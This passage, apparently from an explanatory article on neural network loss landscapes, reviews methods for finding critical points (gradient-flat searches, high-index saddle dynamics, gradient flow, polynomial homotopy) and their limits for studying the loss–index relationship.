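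The results do not disprove the claim, and they do not affect the theorems about random functions and linear networks or the observation that large networks usually train well. The curve may also reflect a real tendency for the regions these searches visit to have more negative curvature at higher losses. However, that would describe the landscape away from critical points and would not rule out bad minima. Frye and colleagues used very small networks, but they expect larger ones to have even more gradient-flat regions because those networks' Hessians have more near-zero eigenvalues.

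### Searches that do not stop at gradient-flat points

High-index saddle dynamics avoids this fault. Reversing parts of the gradient does not change its length, so the step is zero only where the gradient is zero. But in their tests on neural networks, Luo et al. and Du et al. searched for saddles they already knew, so the results don't show how the index varies with the loss across a landscape. Measuring that would require running the search for many values of k and from many starting points.

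Gradient flow also keeps moving wherever the gradient is nonzero. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) uses it to train networks with one hidden layer until they converge to a critical point. Gradient flow can find minima, as well as saddles formed by splitting neurons if their Hessians have no negative eigenvalues. It almost never converges to a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so it cannot test the upper part of the loss–index curve.

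Mehta and colleagues found critical points of linear networks by tracking the solutions of polynomial equations. This method also avoids gradient-flat points and can in principle find every isolated critical point. But the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the method works best with a regulariser that makes the critical points isolated. Frye and colleagues object that such a regulariser changes the landscape. The change matters most in overparameterised networks, where the regulariser has to replace the largest number of zero eigenvalues.
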